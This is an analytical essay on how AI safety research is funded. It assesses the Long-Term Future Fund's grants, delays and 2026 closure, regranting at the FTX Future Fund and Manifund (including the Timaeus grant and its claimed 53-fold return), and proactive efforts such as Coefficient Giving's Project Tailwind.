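Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as Sempere expected. If the six grants with little information did too, the share would be 74%. The uncertainty is larger when measured by money, because those six grants received 36% of it. When Sempere followed up on a few of them, he learned that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

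Even a grant with clear results was hard to judge. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. The average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated that the fund paid roughly 7 cents a view. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends mostly on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which nobody had measured. To evaluate a community centre in Moscow that received $50,000, he had to rely largely on the organiser's account.

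Sempere's categories rate grants against expectations, so they don't measure how much good the grants did. A modest project that went to plan could rate higher than an ambitious one that fell slightly short. He also didn't look at rejected applicants, some of whom may have done the same work without the fund. He found the results a little disappointing but thought they might reflect a sensible amount of risk for a hits-based funder.

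People who had already done similar work did noticeably better. A fund could raise its success rate by supporting only them, but it would miss people who can't afford to work unpaid first.

### Well-known grantees

Bergal's list of standout grants includes MATS, the podcast AXRP, Miles, the researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy, and Manifold Markets, a prediction market whose co-founder Austin Chen later started Manifund. Zhang believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund paid to study sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable patterns inside language models. One such researcher received $40,000 every six months for two years.

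These examples show that small grants can reach people who go on to do important work, but not how often this happens, because Bergal chose them for their success and nobody has followed up the fund's other grants in the same way. Other funders also supported several of these people and projects. Anthropic might have hired the same researchers if they had spent those years at a university. People also disagree about how valuable the research was. When Zhang circulated his praise of it, a senior figure in technical AI safety objected that Anthropic's own work on the subject was much more valuable.

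The change in the fund's bar allows a better, though still rough, test of what its grants achieved. Applicants who scored between 2.0 and 2.9 usually got money in early 2022 but usually didn't in August 2023. The test would compare what the two groups were doing three years later, though their job prospects also differed. In 2023 the managers said they were working on retrospective evaluations, especially of grants that let people study or retrain, and hoped to involve outside groups. They had nothing public to share then.

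### Delays, silence and missing reports

From January 2022 to April 2023, half of applicants heard back within 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history, as of August 2023, was higher, at 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal took much of the blame for the delays. She thought that people who did the work alongside another job, without a real manager, struggled to meet deadlines.

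A shortage of money caused some of the delay. In mid-2023 the managers paused about 40% of the applications that had passed the bar, choosing the weakest, in the hope of receiving more donations. Some of the applicants didn't know they were on hold. One who had applied in April reported emailing twice in four months without an answer, and a manager apologised.

One organisation, AI Safety Support, ran out of money while it waited for the fund's decision, and its leader gave up running it. A donor who could have paid for a year of its work had hesitated, taking the delay as a sign that the fund's managers had concerns about the group. In fact, the managers were short of money and would already have rejected the group if it had been below their normal bar. A funder can also be misled by not knowing that another funder has rejected a project.

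In September 2023 a critic pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and argued that donors should find another alternative to Open Philanthropy if the fund couldn't do basic things well. Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders. An experienced charity fundraiser guessed that two months was still a shorter wait than at 80% of foundations.

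More complaints appeared in the discussion of *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a post about a sister fund with the same management. One applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund described a four-month wait and unanswered emails. Others said that managers had asked for information already in the application or given reasons for rejection that seemed wrong. Parikh said that some applicants had been slow to reply or hadn't provided the information clearly.

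He also published figures for all four EA Funds. People who had applied in the previous 90 days had a median wait of 20 days, and users of an anonymous feedback form rated their overall satisfaction at 4.67 out of 5. But nobody who applied in the previous 90 days could have waited longer than that, so the median leaves out the long waits people were complaining about.

In *Uncommon career advice*, a former applicant compared losing a grant to being fired by someone you have never met. The applicant wanted funders to set firm dates for decisions and to prioritize good communication over a shorter average wait. This would take less staff time than judging applications faster. A short message to everyone on hold in 2023 might have been enough for AI Safety Support to get its money.

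The fund once published detailed explanations of its grants. Bergal stopped requiring them because the managers were overwhelmed with applications and she cared more about making good grants than about informing the public. She also let grantees ask for privacy, which she thought brought in better applicants. The managers later resumed the reports, but as of mid-2026 the latest one covered grants only up to March 2024. In that report, about a quarter of the money went to grantees who wanted anonymity or no public report.

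Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, thought that managers with little time relied on their personal networks, which made people they knew much more likely to get money. Less public scrutiny made this complaint harder to answer. Kagan didn't return to the fund after a break, partly because of this reliance on networks, and wanted it to hire full-time managers even if they had less expertise.

### The end of the fund

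The fund advertised for a full-time chair in October 2023 (*The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023), and by 2024 Parikh was its chair. In spring 2026 it was looking for a new full-time leader. EA Funds admitted in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants had waited too long, and the change of leadership risked further delays. On 11 August the managers announced they were closing the fund instead of handing it over.

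Parikh explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable, and many more funders now made small AI safety grants. He also didn't think the hours available for evaluation were the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He was more concerned that the field was slow to notice important, underrated ideas. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to notice them because they lose touch with the work they fund, which is why the fund had relied on part-timers.

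Legal and reputational concerns had also limited what the fund would consider. Many of the grants that excited Parikh most went to individuals or companies, or came close to political advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he found himself avoiding ideas that would be hard for it to handle. Part of the effect of legal difficulty is therefore to add to the time needed to evaluate a grant, which matters most for small grants.

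The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers planned to give roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees on the money because Habryka was a manager of the old fund and the founder of Lightcone Commons. A commenter welcomed this but pointed out that the managers might still favour friends and former colleagues.

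### What BlueDot and others can replace

BlueDot Impact's rapid grants now fund much of the same kind of work as the Long-Term Future Fund. BlueDot began making grants on a significant scale in 2026, mainly to individuals and new projects. Manifund expects it to give $11 million that year, almost twice what the Long-Term Future Fund usually gave annually. BlueDot has the equivalent of about one full-time employee to allocate that money.

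BlueDot would then be granting $5,500 for each working hour. If the average grant were $10,000, it would make 1,100 grants and have less than two hours for each, before counting the time taken by rejected applications. That may be enough to assess a request for a few hundred dollars of computing power, or an applicant whom BlueDot already knows from its courses. It's much less than the extra 5 to 10 hours that a Long-Term Future Fund manager once thought necessary for an unknown applicant with a demanding plan. BlueDot's grants are also too recent for anyone to know how well they work.

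Coefficient Giving now takes applications from people who want to move into work on catastrophic risks, and aims to answer within six weeks. Regrantors, individuals who have a budget to give away on their own judgement, can also provide small sums.

The Transformative AI Fund is the most direct replacement. It has a full-time team, and most of its grants are between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It accepts applications at any time, and Lundin, who runs it, expects some of its best grants to go to projects he would never have thought to ask for. He has promised quarterly reports but won't commit to a response time until he is sure the fund can meet it. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* lists an outside evaluation for early 2027.

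None of this fully replaces the old fund for people working on other catastrophic risks. The Transformative AI Fund supports work on biological or nuclear dangers only where it involves AI, and BlueDot's grants are for AI safety. The 2023 list of narrowly rejected applications also included a researcher who needed $25,000 to study how Australia could survive a distant nuclear war. That researcher would have fewer places to apply today.

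## Regranting at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to people who already know a field well, called regrantors, and lets each of them make grants alone. This can spare the donor much of the work of getting to know strangers, which took up many of the Long-Term Future Fund managers' hours. The FTX Future Fund tried regranting with more than 100 people in 2022, and Manifund has run a much smaller programme for AI safety every year since 2023.

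### Why regrant?

A regrantor who has supervised an applicant for three months has already done most of the evaluation. In the earlier example, a $50,000 grant that took 20 hours to evaluate had to do 11 units of good per dollar to be worth making. If a regrantor needs only two hours to evaluate it, the same grant has to do only 2 units per dollar.

Manifund (2026) also argues that a newcomer's best few grants may do more good than a professional's weakest ones, because location, contacts and expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see. It adds that a regranting programme can grow faster than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage staff. The programme can instead give budgets to more people and then increase the budgets of those who choose well.

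Regrantors mostly know applicants through friendship, mentoring or a shared office. They may judge friends too kindly, and an applicant whom no regrantor knows may not be considered. Regrantors can also duplicate work by investigating the same project separately, or all wait for someone else to fund it. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over two organisations that everyone thought were obviously good.

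The most serious risk of regranting is that one careless person will fund something harmful that everyone else has refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs the same risk with its twelve judges, but the risk grows with the number of people. If each person independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one would fund it is 46% with twelve judges and 99% with 100 regrantors. Unlike SFF's judges, regrantors also don't have to discuss the project with anyone.

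A donor can reduce this risk by having staff check every grant for harm and conflicts of interest before payment. These checks take less time than deciding whether a project is excellent, so the programme can keep most of its time savings.

### The Future Fund's three methods

The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in late February 2022, and its staff wanted to learn which ways of giving money away would work at scale. By late June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) compares the methods the staff had used.

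| Method | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
| Total | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

AI received 15% of the money, less than either biosecurity or the effective altruism movement itself. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants and supplied about half of the AI money.

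The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. Evaluating them took staff about twice as long as they had hoped, partly because they debated many borderline cases. Their first impressions predicted most of the decisions. The first reviewers gave about 340 applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or about 61. They gave about 390 others a 4 or 5, and the fund seems to have accepted only about five of those. Staff could probably have rejected most of that second group immediately without losing many grants, though some of the projects they turned down may have deserved money.

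The staff had hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs who were interested in the fund's causes but unknown to it, but most of the promising applications came from effective altruists or people already working in those fields. Readers of the forum version of the update pointed out that a three-week application period gave someone with a full-time job very little time to plan a new organisation. One reader who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter hadn't heard of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The result is weak evidence that outsiders had no promising projects to propose.

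The Future Fund's staff expected the grants they chose themselves to yield little beyond some fairly easy, good ones, the best of which would probably have been funded by someone else. They thought the results roughly matched this expectation. Their largest grant was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy.

### A hundred regrantors

The Future Fund's staff were more excited about regranting than about any other funding method. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. More than 100 people received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and more than 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. Staff screened each proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the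 fund later supported the same projects itself.

One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student with an offer from a law firm, and suggested that he work on biosecurity instead. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned down the firm. He would probably have accepted the firm's offer if the fund had taken two months to decide.

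The fund's staff said they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors chose, and that these projects seemed about as good as the rest. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but this figure covers only the fund's own team. One reader asked whether it would still hold if it included the regrantors' hours.

The staff thought they would probably have made 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, even without deferring to the regrantors. Regranting could add most to their judgement in the other 20%, about $6 million. Those grants may have corrected the staff's blind spots or may have been mistakes, and it was much too early to tell which.

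More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. Of the 168 grants, 110 were under $50,000 and came to only $2 million in total, while the 11 largest came to $23 million. Regranting reached people whose projects a large foundation would find too small to examine, but most of the money went to projects big enough for ordinary evaluation.

The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private. Some readers defended this, arguing that applicants would flood anyone on a public list and tailor proposals to the least careful regrantor. One thought that a publicly known regrantor would suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money. The same reader worried that secrecy encouraged nepotism, and noted that the open call had given outsiders another way to seek funding. The fund had no plans to repeat the call in the next few months.

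### The collapse

The staff planned a fuller review after the trial ended in the autumn. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. On 10 November the team resigned in an open letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. They wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental doubts about the legitimacy of the business behind the fund, and that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Fortune reported the resignation the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

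Grantees who had received money might have to return it, because the lawyers handling the bankruptcy were trying to recover funds for FTX's customers and other creditors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a technical safety group, hadn't spent most of its grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* that it would set the money aside, and by 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs. It thought the moral question of whether to return the money was harder for groups that had already spent it on projects they wouldn't otherwise have started. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academic researchers, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

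Individuals faced the same uncertainty. The blogger behind Aceso Under Glass had received money through a regrantor to find or train research analysts, and describes in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* waiting for the lawyers to ask for it back. The grant was made more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, which made it harder to recover under US law but didn't remove the risk.

Small grants sometimes protected their recipients from lawsuits. The charity Effective Ventures had passed some of its FTX money on to others, and a commenter under *habryka's Quick takes* noted that, according to the court papers on the charity's settlement, suing many of the smaller recipients would have been uneconomical. Grantmakers face the same problem, since evaluating a small grant can cost too much relative to its size.

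Many people had also changed careers because money for AI safety suddenly seemed plentiful. The Future Fund's regrantors had made more than 30 grants for training and career changes by June, and other people had quit their jobs to start organisations. One effective altruist later guessed that perhaps hundreds had made decisions they would regret now that FTX's money was gone. Those who needed a new funder had to look for one just as other funders were becoming more selective.

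FTX's failure would have hurt grantees however the Future Fund had chosen them. But a programme that moves quickly and encourages ambition can lead many people to depend on one donor before anyone has checked how secure the donor's money is. The collapse also prevented the trial's review, which might have shown how well regrantors chose.

### Manifund's version

Manifund grew out of the prediction market Manifold Markets, which had received $1 million from a Future Fund regrantor. According to Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?*, the Future Fund also gave $500,000 for a charitable side project at Manifold.

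In the summer of 2023 Manifund gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million Manifund planned to distribute. Manifund copied the Future Fund's basic method but made almost everything public. Its website lists each grant's regrantor, recipient and amount, along with the regrantor's reasons. Applicants can post proposals for any regrantor or donor to read, so they don't need an introduction. Manifund's staff check that each grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission before paying it.

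At first Manifund didn't pay its regrantors, because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives. Ozzie Gooen thought regrantors should eventually be paid, because the work was demanding. He had seen both the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX programme from the inside, and preferred the Long-Term Future Fund's practice of averaging several people's votes. He also felt that he made better grants as part of a team. Chen replied that for small grants, perhaps those below $20,000, speed mattered more than the benefits of collaboration.

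Because Manifund's list of regrantors was public, outsiders could criticise its choices from the start. In the discussion of the launch, a reader objected that Chen's partner, Rachel Weinberg, had a $50,000 budget although she was young and had no record as a grantmaker. Chen, by then her husband, answered that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her to build the website. He said the two of them had budgets mainly to experience the site as regrantors. The reader then found the arrangement more acceptable, though still a little odd.

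### The first money for Timaeus

Weinberg was one of the four regrantors behind Manifund's best-known grant, which went to Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues. In 2023 they proposed a six-month project on what they called developmental interpretability. They wanted to use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They suspected that this structure appeared at sudden changes called phase transitions, and the project would test whether the idea was worth pursuing. They had applied to SFF and Lightspeed Grants but had no other funding yet.

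Hoogland posted the proposal on Manifund's website. Weinberg offered to add 10% to other regrantors' money, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, accepted. Together they gave the first $112,000, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Contributions from Ryan Kidd, co-director of the MATS training programme, and Marcus Abramovitch brought the total to about $143,000 in August.

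Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, considers Hubinger's grant for Hoogland's research an ideal use of regranting, because it let donors benefit from knowledge that only Hubinger had. Richardson, who worked for Manifund, couldn't confidently judge the research plan. A funder without an expert would have had to find one or rely on Hoogland's reputation.

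The four contributions weren't independent. Manifund later said that Kidd and Weinberg added money partly because Hubinger had endorsed the project. Kidd also helped run the programme where Hubinger had taught Hoogland. A critic of regranting could describe these facts as a small network funding one of its members. Nobody can tell from the relationship alone whether a grant is a well-informed choice or a favour.

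The team launched an organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023, and SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn. In 2024 Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for another $670,000 and received $80,680. Adam Gleave, who leads the research group FAR.AI, supported that request but disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked in FAR.AI's shared office. He hadn't had time to study the research in depth and asked others not to defer to him on it.

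In August 2026, more than a year after the work had ended, Hoogland reported on the outcomes of the four projects in Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The team never built the planned detector for hidden behaviour in AI models, though other researchers completed a similar project. It studied questions related to a second project instead of attempting the project itself. The other two contributed to papers, though the main study planned for one of them was never published. Timaeus had received only 12% of the funding it asked for, so donors could hardly have expected it to do everything it proposed.

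Much larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $2 million in 2025 and another grant, which its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists at $1,557,000. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

### A 53-fold return?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grant as if it had bought shares in a startup. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and compares this with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

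$32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53

On this basis, the original $143,000 would now be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had received for all their grants so far.

The 20% share is cautious judging by the founders, since four of the seven Resolution lists came from Timaeus. But the calculation uses the full $160 million, of which Coefficient has firmly committed only $108 million. Using $108 million, the original grant would be worth about $5.2 million, roughly the same as the regranting budget.

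The calculation also ignores dilution. When a startup sells new shares, each earlier investor owns a smaller part of the company. If each year's donors from 2024 to 2026 had bought 20% of Timaeus, the first donors would have kept 51% of their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Their $143,000 would then be worth about $3.9 million, even if the full $160 million counted.

A more basic problem is that the calculation measures how much money an organisation attracts, so it would give a higher return if Resolution had asked for more. Coefficient's decision is evidence that well-informed grantmakers admire the team, but not that the research has made AI safer. Resolution is too new to have shown much yet.

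Investors also keep their shares even if someone else would have funded the company, whereas donors can take credit only for the difference they made. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later money anyway, and SFF gave it three times as much as Manifund had within months. Hoogland says the first grant let the team start months earlier. He is also "pretty sure" it helped significantly to win the later funding, because other funders could see who supported the work and why. Hoogland knows the history best, but he was thanking a donor when he said this and may have overstated the grant's effect.

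The Timaeus example shows that regrantors can recognise a promising team early and cheaply in a difficult field. It doesn't show how often they do, because Manifund chose it for fundraising after Timaeus had succeeded. If 2% of new projects became this successful, a funder who picked 50 at random would have a 64% chance of backing at least one. Timaeus had already applied to the funder that supported it next, so it wasn't a project that everyone else had missed, and regranting mainly saved it time.

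### Other regrants

To find its other successes, Manifund asked an AI model to rank all its past regrants. It published the model's top five choices and its eighth. Timaeus was one of these six, and the others are listed below, with two related grants shown separately.

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour | $335,000 | Grew from 8 people to about 40 |
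| WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Became the standard test for research on removing such knowledge |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
| Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher | $25,000 | Now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
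| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Built interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use |

Long's grant is better evidence than Timaeus's that regrantors can find neglected projects. The regrantor Joel Becker learned that Long needed little more than a desk and access to AI models, with almost no engineers' time, but that Long wasn't sure whether to ask for them. Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. The following year, Good Ventures declined to fund work on Long's subject. At the rate Coefficient's technical team made grants in 2025, a $7,200 grant would justify about 19 minutes of work.

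Becker gave a similar reason for supporting ChinaTalk. He thought philanthropists avoided China partly because they lacked expertise and partly because of politics. Apollo is a weaker example, since it had already received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

Richardson also described three regrants that he thought suited the programme less well, including grants to Epoch AI and SaferAI. Epoch AI received $200,000 for a test of AI models. The test was confidential, so the public couldn't judge it, and Richardson feared that it might help companies make AI more capable. SaferAI, a French policy group, received $100,000, and he worried that it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave, who made that grant, replied that SaferAI was one of very few effective groups in Europe and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

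In the third case, Dan Hendrycks used $250,000 of his budget for a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought this could be a good use of money but a poor use of regranting, because donors who trusted Hendrycks's own organisation could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, saying that his earlier grant for WMDP was similar and had had more time to produce results. WMDP is now on Manifund's list of successes, so a conflict of interest doesn't rule out a good grant, but it does make the regrantor's approval weaker evidence for everyone else.

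Manifund's openness has sometimes brought in other funders. Gavin Leech asked for at least $8,000 to write a survey of AI safety research, and two regrantors gave him $9,000. An Open Philanthropy employee then noticed the project in a forum post, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was later less sure than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good.

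### Results and the 2026 budget

In 2025, Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund wanted them to make mostly small grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and could get money to a recipient in less than a week. It also expected them to spend at least five hours a month on the work, according to its announcement of that year's programme. If each spent exactly five hours, they directed about $2,600 an hour, slightly less than the $3,000 or so at the Long-Term Future Fund. On these rough figures, regranting doesn't let people evaluate many more dollars per hour. Its advantage is that it uses the spare hours of people who already know some of the applicants and wouldn't leave their jobs to become grantmakers.

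Manifund mostly doesn't invite professional grantmakers as regrantors, because they can already direct money elsewhere. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, which rarely considers grants below $200,000. As a regrantor, O'Gara can make smaller grants and support projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

For 2026, Manifund sought at least $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors to start with $100,000 each and for the best to receive more. Under its more ambitious target of $5 million, 15 regrantors with good records might start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each, a total of $4 million. Donors also pay 5% towards Manifund's costs.

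People with at least $50,000 of their own to give can now join as regrantors too. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* explains that it handles the contracts and payments, which makes it easier to support individuals from a donor-advised fund. It can also arrange loans to companies and investments in them.

Regranting remains a very small part of AI safety funding. Even $5 million would be less than 0.3% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026. But Manifund publishes its grants, so an outsider could check how all of them turned out, as Sempere did for the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees, instead of relying on the successes Manifund selected.

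## The search for projects nobody has proposed

A regrantor can find a project that a foundation's staff would overlook, but usually only if someone already wants to do it. Some gaps in AI safety exist because no team has asked anyone for money. To fill one, a funder has to work out what is missing, find someone to build it, and help that person get started.

### What active grantmaking involves

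Coefficient Giving's governance team studies an area, such as information security or the character that companies give their AI models, to find important work that nobody is doing. Staff then outline an organisation that could do the work and approach potential leaders. When someone accepts, they comment on plans, advise on early decisions and help with key hires.

An ordinary applicant chooses a problem, finds colleagues and draws up a budget before sending the funder a proposal. In active grantmaking, the funder's staff do these things, and they also spend time on gaps that turn out to be unimportant and on candidates who say no.

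Suppose staff spend 100 hours choosing which gap to fill, 5 hours on each of 20 possible founders before one accepts, and 100 hours helping that founder. If the first grant is $2 million, they have allocated about $6,700 per hour. If they instead spend 60 hours investigating an unsolicited $2 million proposal and fund it, they allocate about $33,000 per hour. The new organisation therefore has to produce five times as much surplus good per dollar to be an equally good use of staff time. Later grants don't remove this difference, because the funder can renew its support for the ordinary applicant too.

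Counterfactual impact can close part of the gap. If half of the good proposals that arrive would have been funded elsewhere, and the new organisation would never have existed otherwise, the new organisation needs only 2.5 times as much surplus. But if its founder would otherwise have done useful safety research, the new organisation also has to make up for that loss.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving made more proactive grantmaking one of its goals for 2026, and in September it turned its search for founders into a public campaign with *Project Tailwind*. The call is for "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs who want to build something markets won't pay for and care more about solving a big problem than about profit. Coefficient Giving thinks many of the best candidates work at leading AI companies and could do more good by starting their own projects.

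Coefficient offers to fund the founders it chooses. It is also recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, contacting more candidates directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

These measures mostly reduce the time staff spend finding founders. In the example above, staff spent 100 hours on 20 candidates. If scouts sent only people they knew to be suitable, and one in five accepted, staff would need 25 hours. The total would fall only from 300 hours to 225, though, because choosing the gap and helping the founder would take as long as before. Like regrantors, scouts can recommend only people they know, but the public call lets other people apply.

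Coefficient says that top talent is the bottleneck and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Its recruitment posts earlier in the year stressed the shortage of grantmakers, but both shortages can exist at once. Coefficient also expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets. It will therefore turn away some founders with good ideas of their own while it looks for people to carry out ideas it likes better.

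Tailwind was three months old in early December 2026, too new to show much. The best evidence for the approach is still Muehlhauser's report that his team has had strong success with it, but he wrote that while recruiting.

### Why companies, governments and universities leave gaps

Coefficient argues that until recently AI had nothing like the safeguards in other industries that can cause serious harm. It points to certification authorities and accident investigators in aviation, trial regulators and disease surveillance in medicine, and independent auditors and deposit insurance in finance.

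But many of those institutions depend on the law. An airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate, and many companies have to hire an auditor. A founder with philanthropic money can hire inspectors but can't make an AI company let them in. In such cases, getting a law passed or finding a willing customer may be harder than finding a founder.

Earlier in 2026, Coefficient's governance team said it wanted dozens of new projects. Its examples included more specialised outside auditors, better ways to monitor AI models' written reasoning, a highly credible scorecard of AI companies, and technology for verifying agreements. The last two show why a useful project might have no other backer.

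A scorecard would tell the public how well each company manages the dangers of its models. Companies can't credibly grade themselves, and a grader they paid would have a reason to be lenient. A government might hesitate to give a low mark to a company that it relies on or hopes will beat foreign rivals. Academics are more independent, but universities mainly reward new findings, and a scorecard means repeating the same work every few months. Academic publishing is also slow, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that people who expect a breakthrough in AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

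Verification technology would let countries check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, for example by showing how a data centre uses its chips without revealing the models inside. Companies have no customer for it until such an agreement exists. Governments might not pay for it until they are negotiating, and they might not negotiate limits they cannot check. Each side would also distrust equipment the other had built. Academics can develop the underlying methods, but someone then has to build devices, attack them to find weaknesses, and persuade officials to use them, which takes years and produces few papers.

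These arguments explain why there might be too little of this work, but they don't show that there is none. Governments and universities already supply a lot of safety research when it resembles ordinary research. The British Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions, and UK AISI lists mathematics, economics and cognitive science among the fields it funded.

### Other ways to search

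A funder can also choose a gap and invite teams to propose projects that fill it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call run with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. Astralis has in mind the UK, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and the EU, among others. Some of them provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they could also supply independent testers or neutral parties to verify an agreement. Astralis points out that the EU passed the first binding rules aimed at leading AI companies and that other countries copied the UK's AI Safety Institute.

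Most of the grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. If they average $500,000, Astralis will make about 20. The first application takes less than an hour. Six advisers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, supply knowledge that the staff may lack. Applications closed on 23 October, and Astralis promised final decisions within eight weeks, so some applicants may not hear until 18 December. Julian Hazell, who helped write the call, used to work at Coefficient. Coefficient's own open call for governance projects had closed in January, so Astralis's call gave some of the same people somewhere to apply.

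Other calls do more to help create organisations. Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund invited proposals on digital minds and said they might give new organisations free help with operations. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* covers ways to stop a small group from using AI to gain control over everyone else. It offers project grants and also career funding, which could help if too few people are ready to work on the problem. The incubator Catalyze Impact helps founders start AI safety organisations and has presented 11 of them. One of these, the AI Leadership Collective, helps employees of leading AI companies start safety projects within those companies, though Coefficient would like some of these employees to leave.

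The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious science and technology, looks for less common research directions. It says its earlier AI safety programme gave about $5 million a year. In 2026 it opened a call, described in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, for subjects that it considers largely neglected and believes it is well suited to fund. They include computers that individuals or communities own and control, insurance against AI risks, nanotechnology, and whole-brain emulation. In *Coordination and accountability*, the institute also asks for ways to keep AI safe without making one institution or model responsible for all oversight.

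Foresight's grants are usually between $30,000 and $100,000, a size that Coefficient's staff have little time to evaluate. But Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at its centres in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases, so someone with a neglected idea who lives elsewhere may still have nowhere to apply. Applicants can let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which gives some of them another chance at funding without having to reapply.

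The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund looks for projects that need money urgently and funds them quickly, rather than looking for neglected subjects. Based on Manifund's estimates of its staff and giving, the fund will allocate about $20,000 per working hour in 2026, close to the rate of Coefficient's technical team the year before. It was paying for technical safety research before Open Philanthropy expanded its own work in that area. Coefficient Giving says that in other cases, too, it has wished different funders had made different bets. A second funder with its own advisers is therefore useful even if it is less skilled than the first.

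AE Studio, a software consultancy, has a programme for what it calls neglected approaches to aligning AI, and has surveyed alignment researchers. Surveys can show whether researchers think their field has overlooked good ideas, but they are less helpful for deciding what to fund. If 60 out of 100 researchers say that the field is too narrow, each may have a different idea in mind, and most may dislike the others' ideas. A funder would learn more by asking each researcher to rate the same list of projects.

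### Overlooked, unpromising or impossible to staff

Funders often call an area neglected because few people work on it. There may be so few because funders missed the area, because well-informed people thought it was a poor use of money, or because nobody able to do the work is available. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Evidence | Funders missed it | It is a poor idea | Nobody able is available |
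|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' records | Few proposals examined | Several refused for similar reasons | Staff wanted to fund it but found no leader |
| Independent experts | Many rate it highly | Most rate it low, including some who have worked on it | Many rate it highly but can't name anyone to do it |
| An open call | Several good proposals | Proposals from capable people, but with weak plans | Few proposals, or weak teams |
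| Higher pay or training | Little change | More proposals, but no better | Better teams apply |

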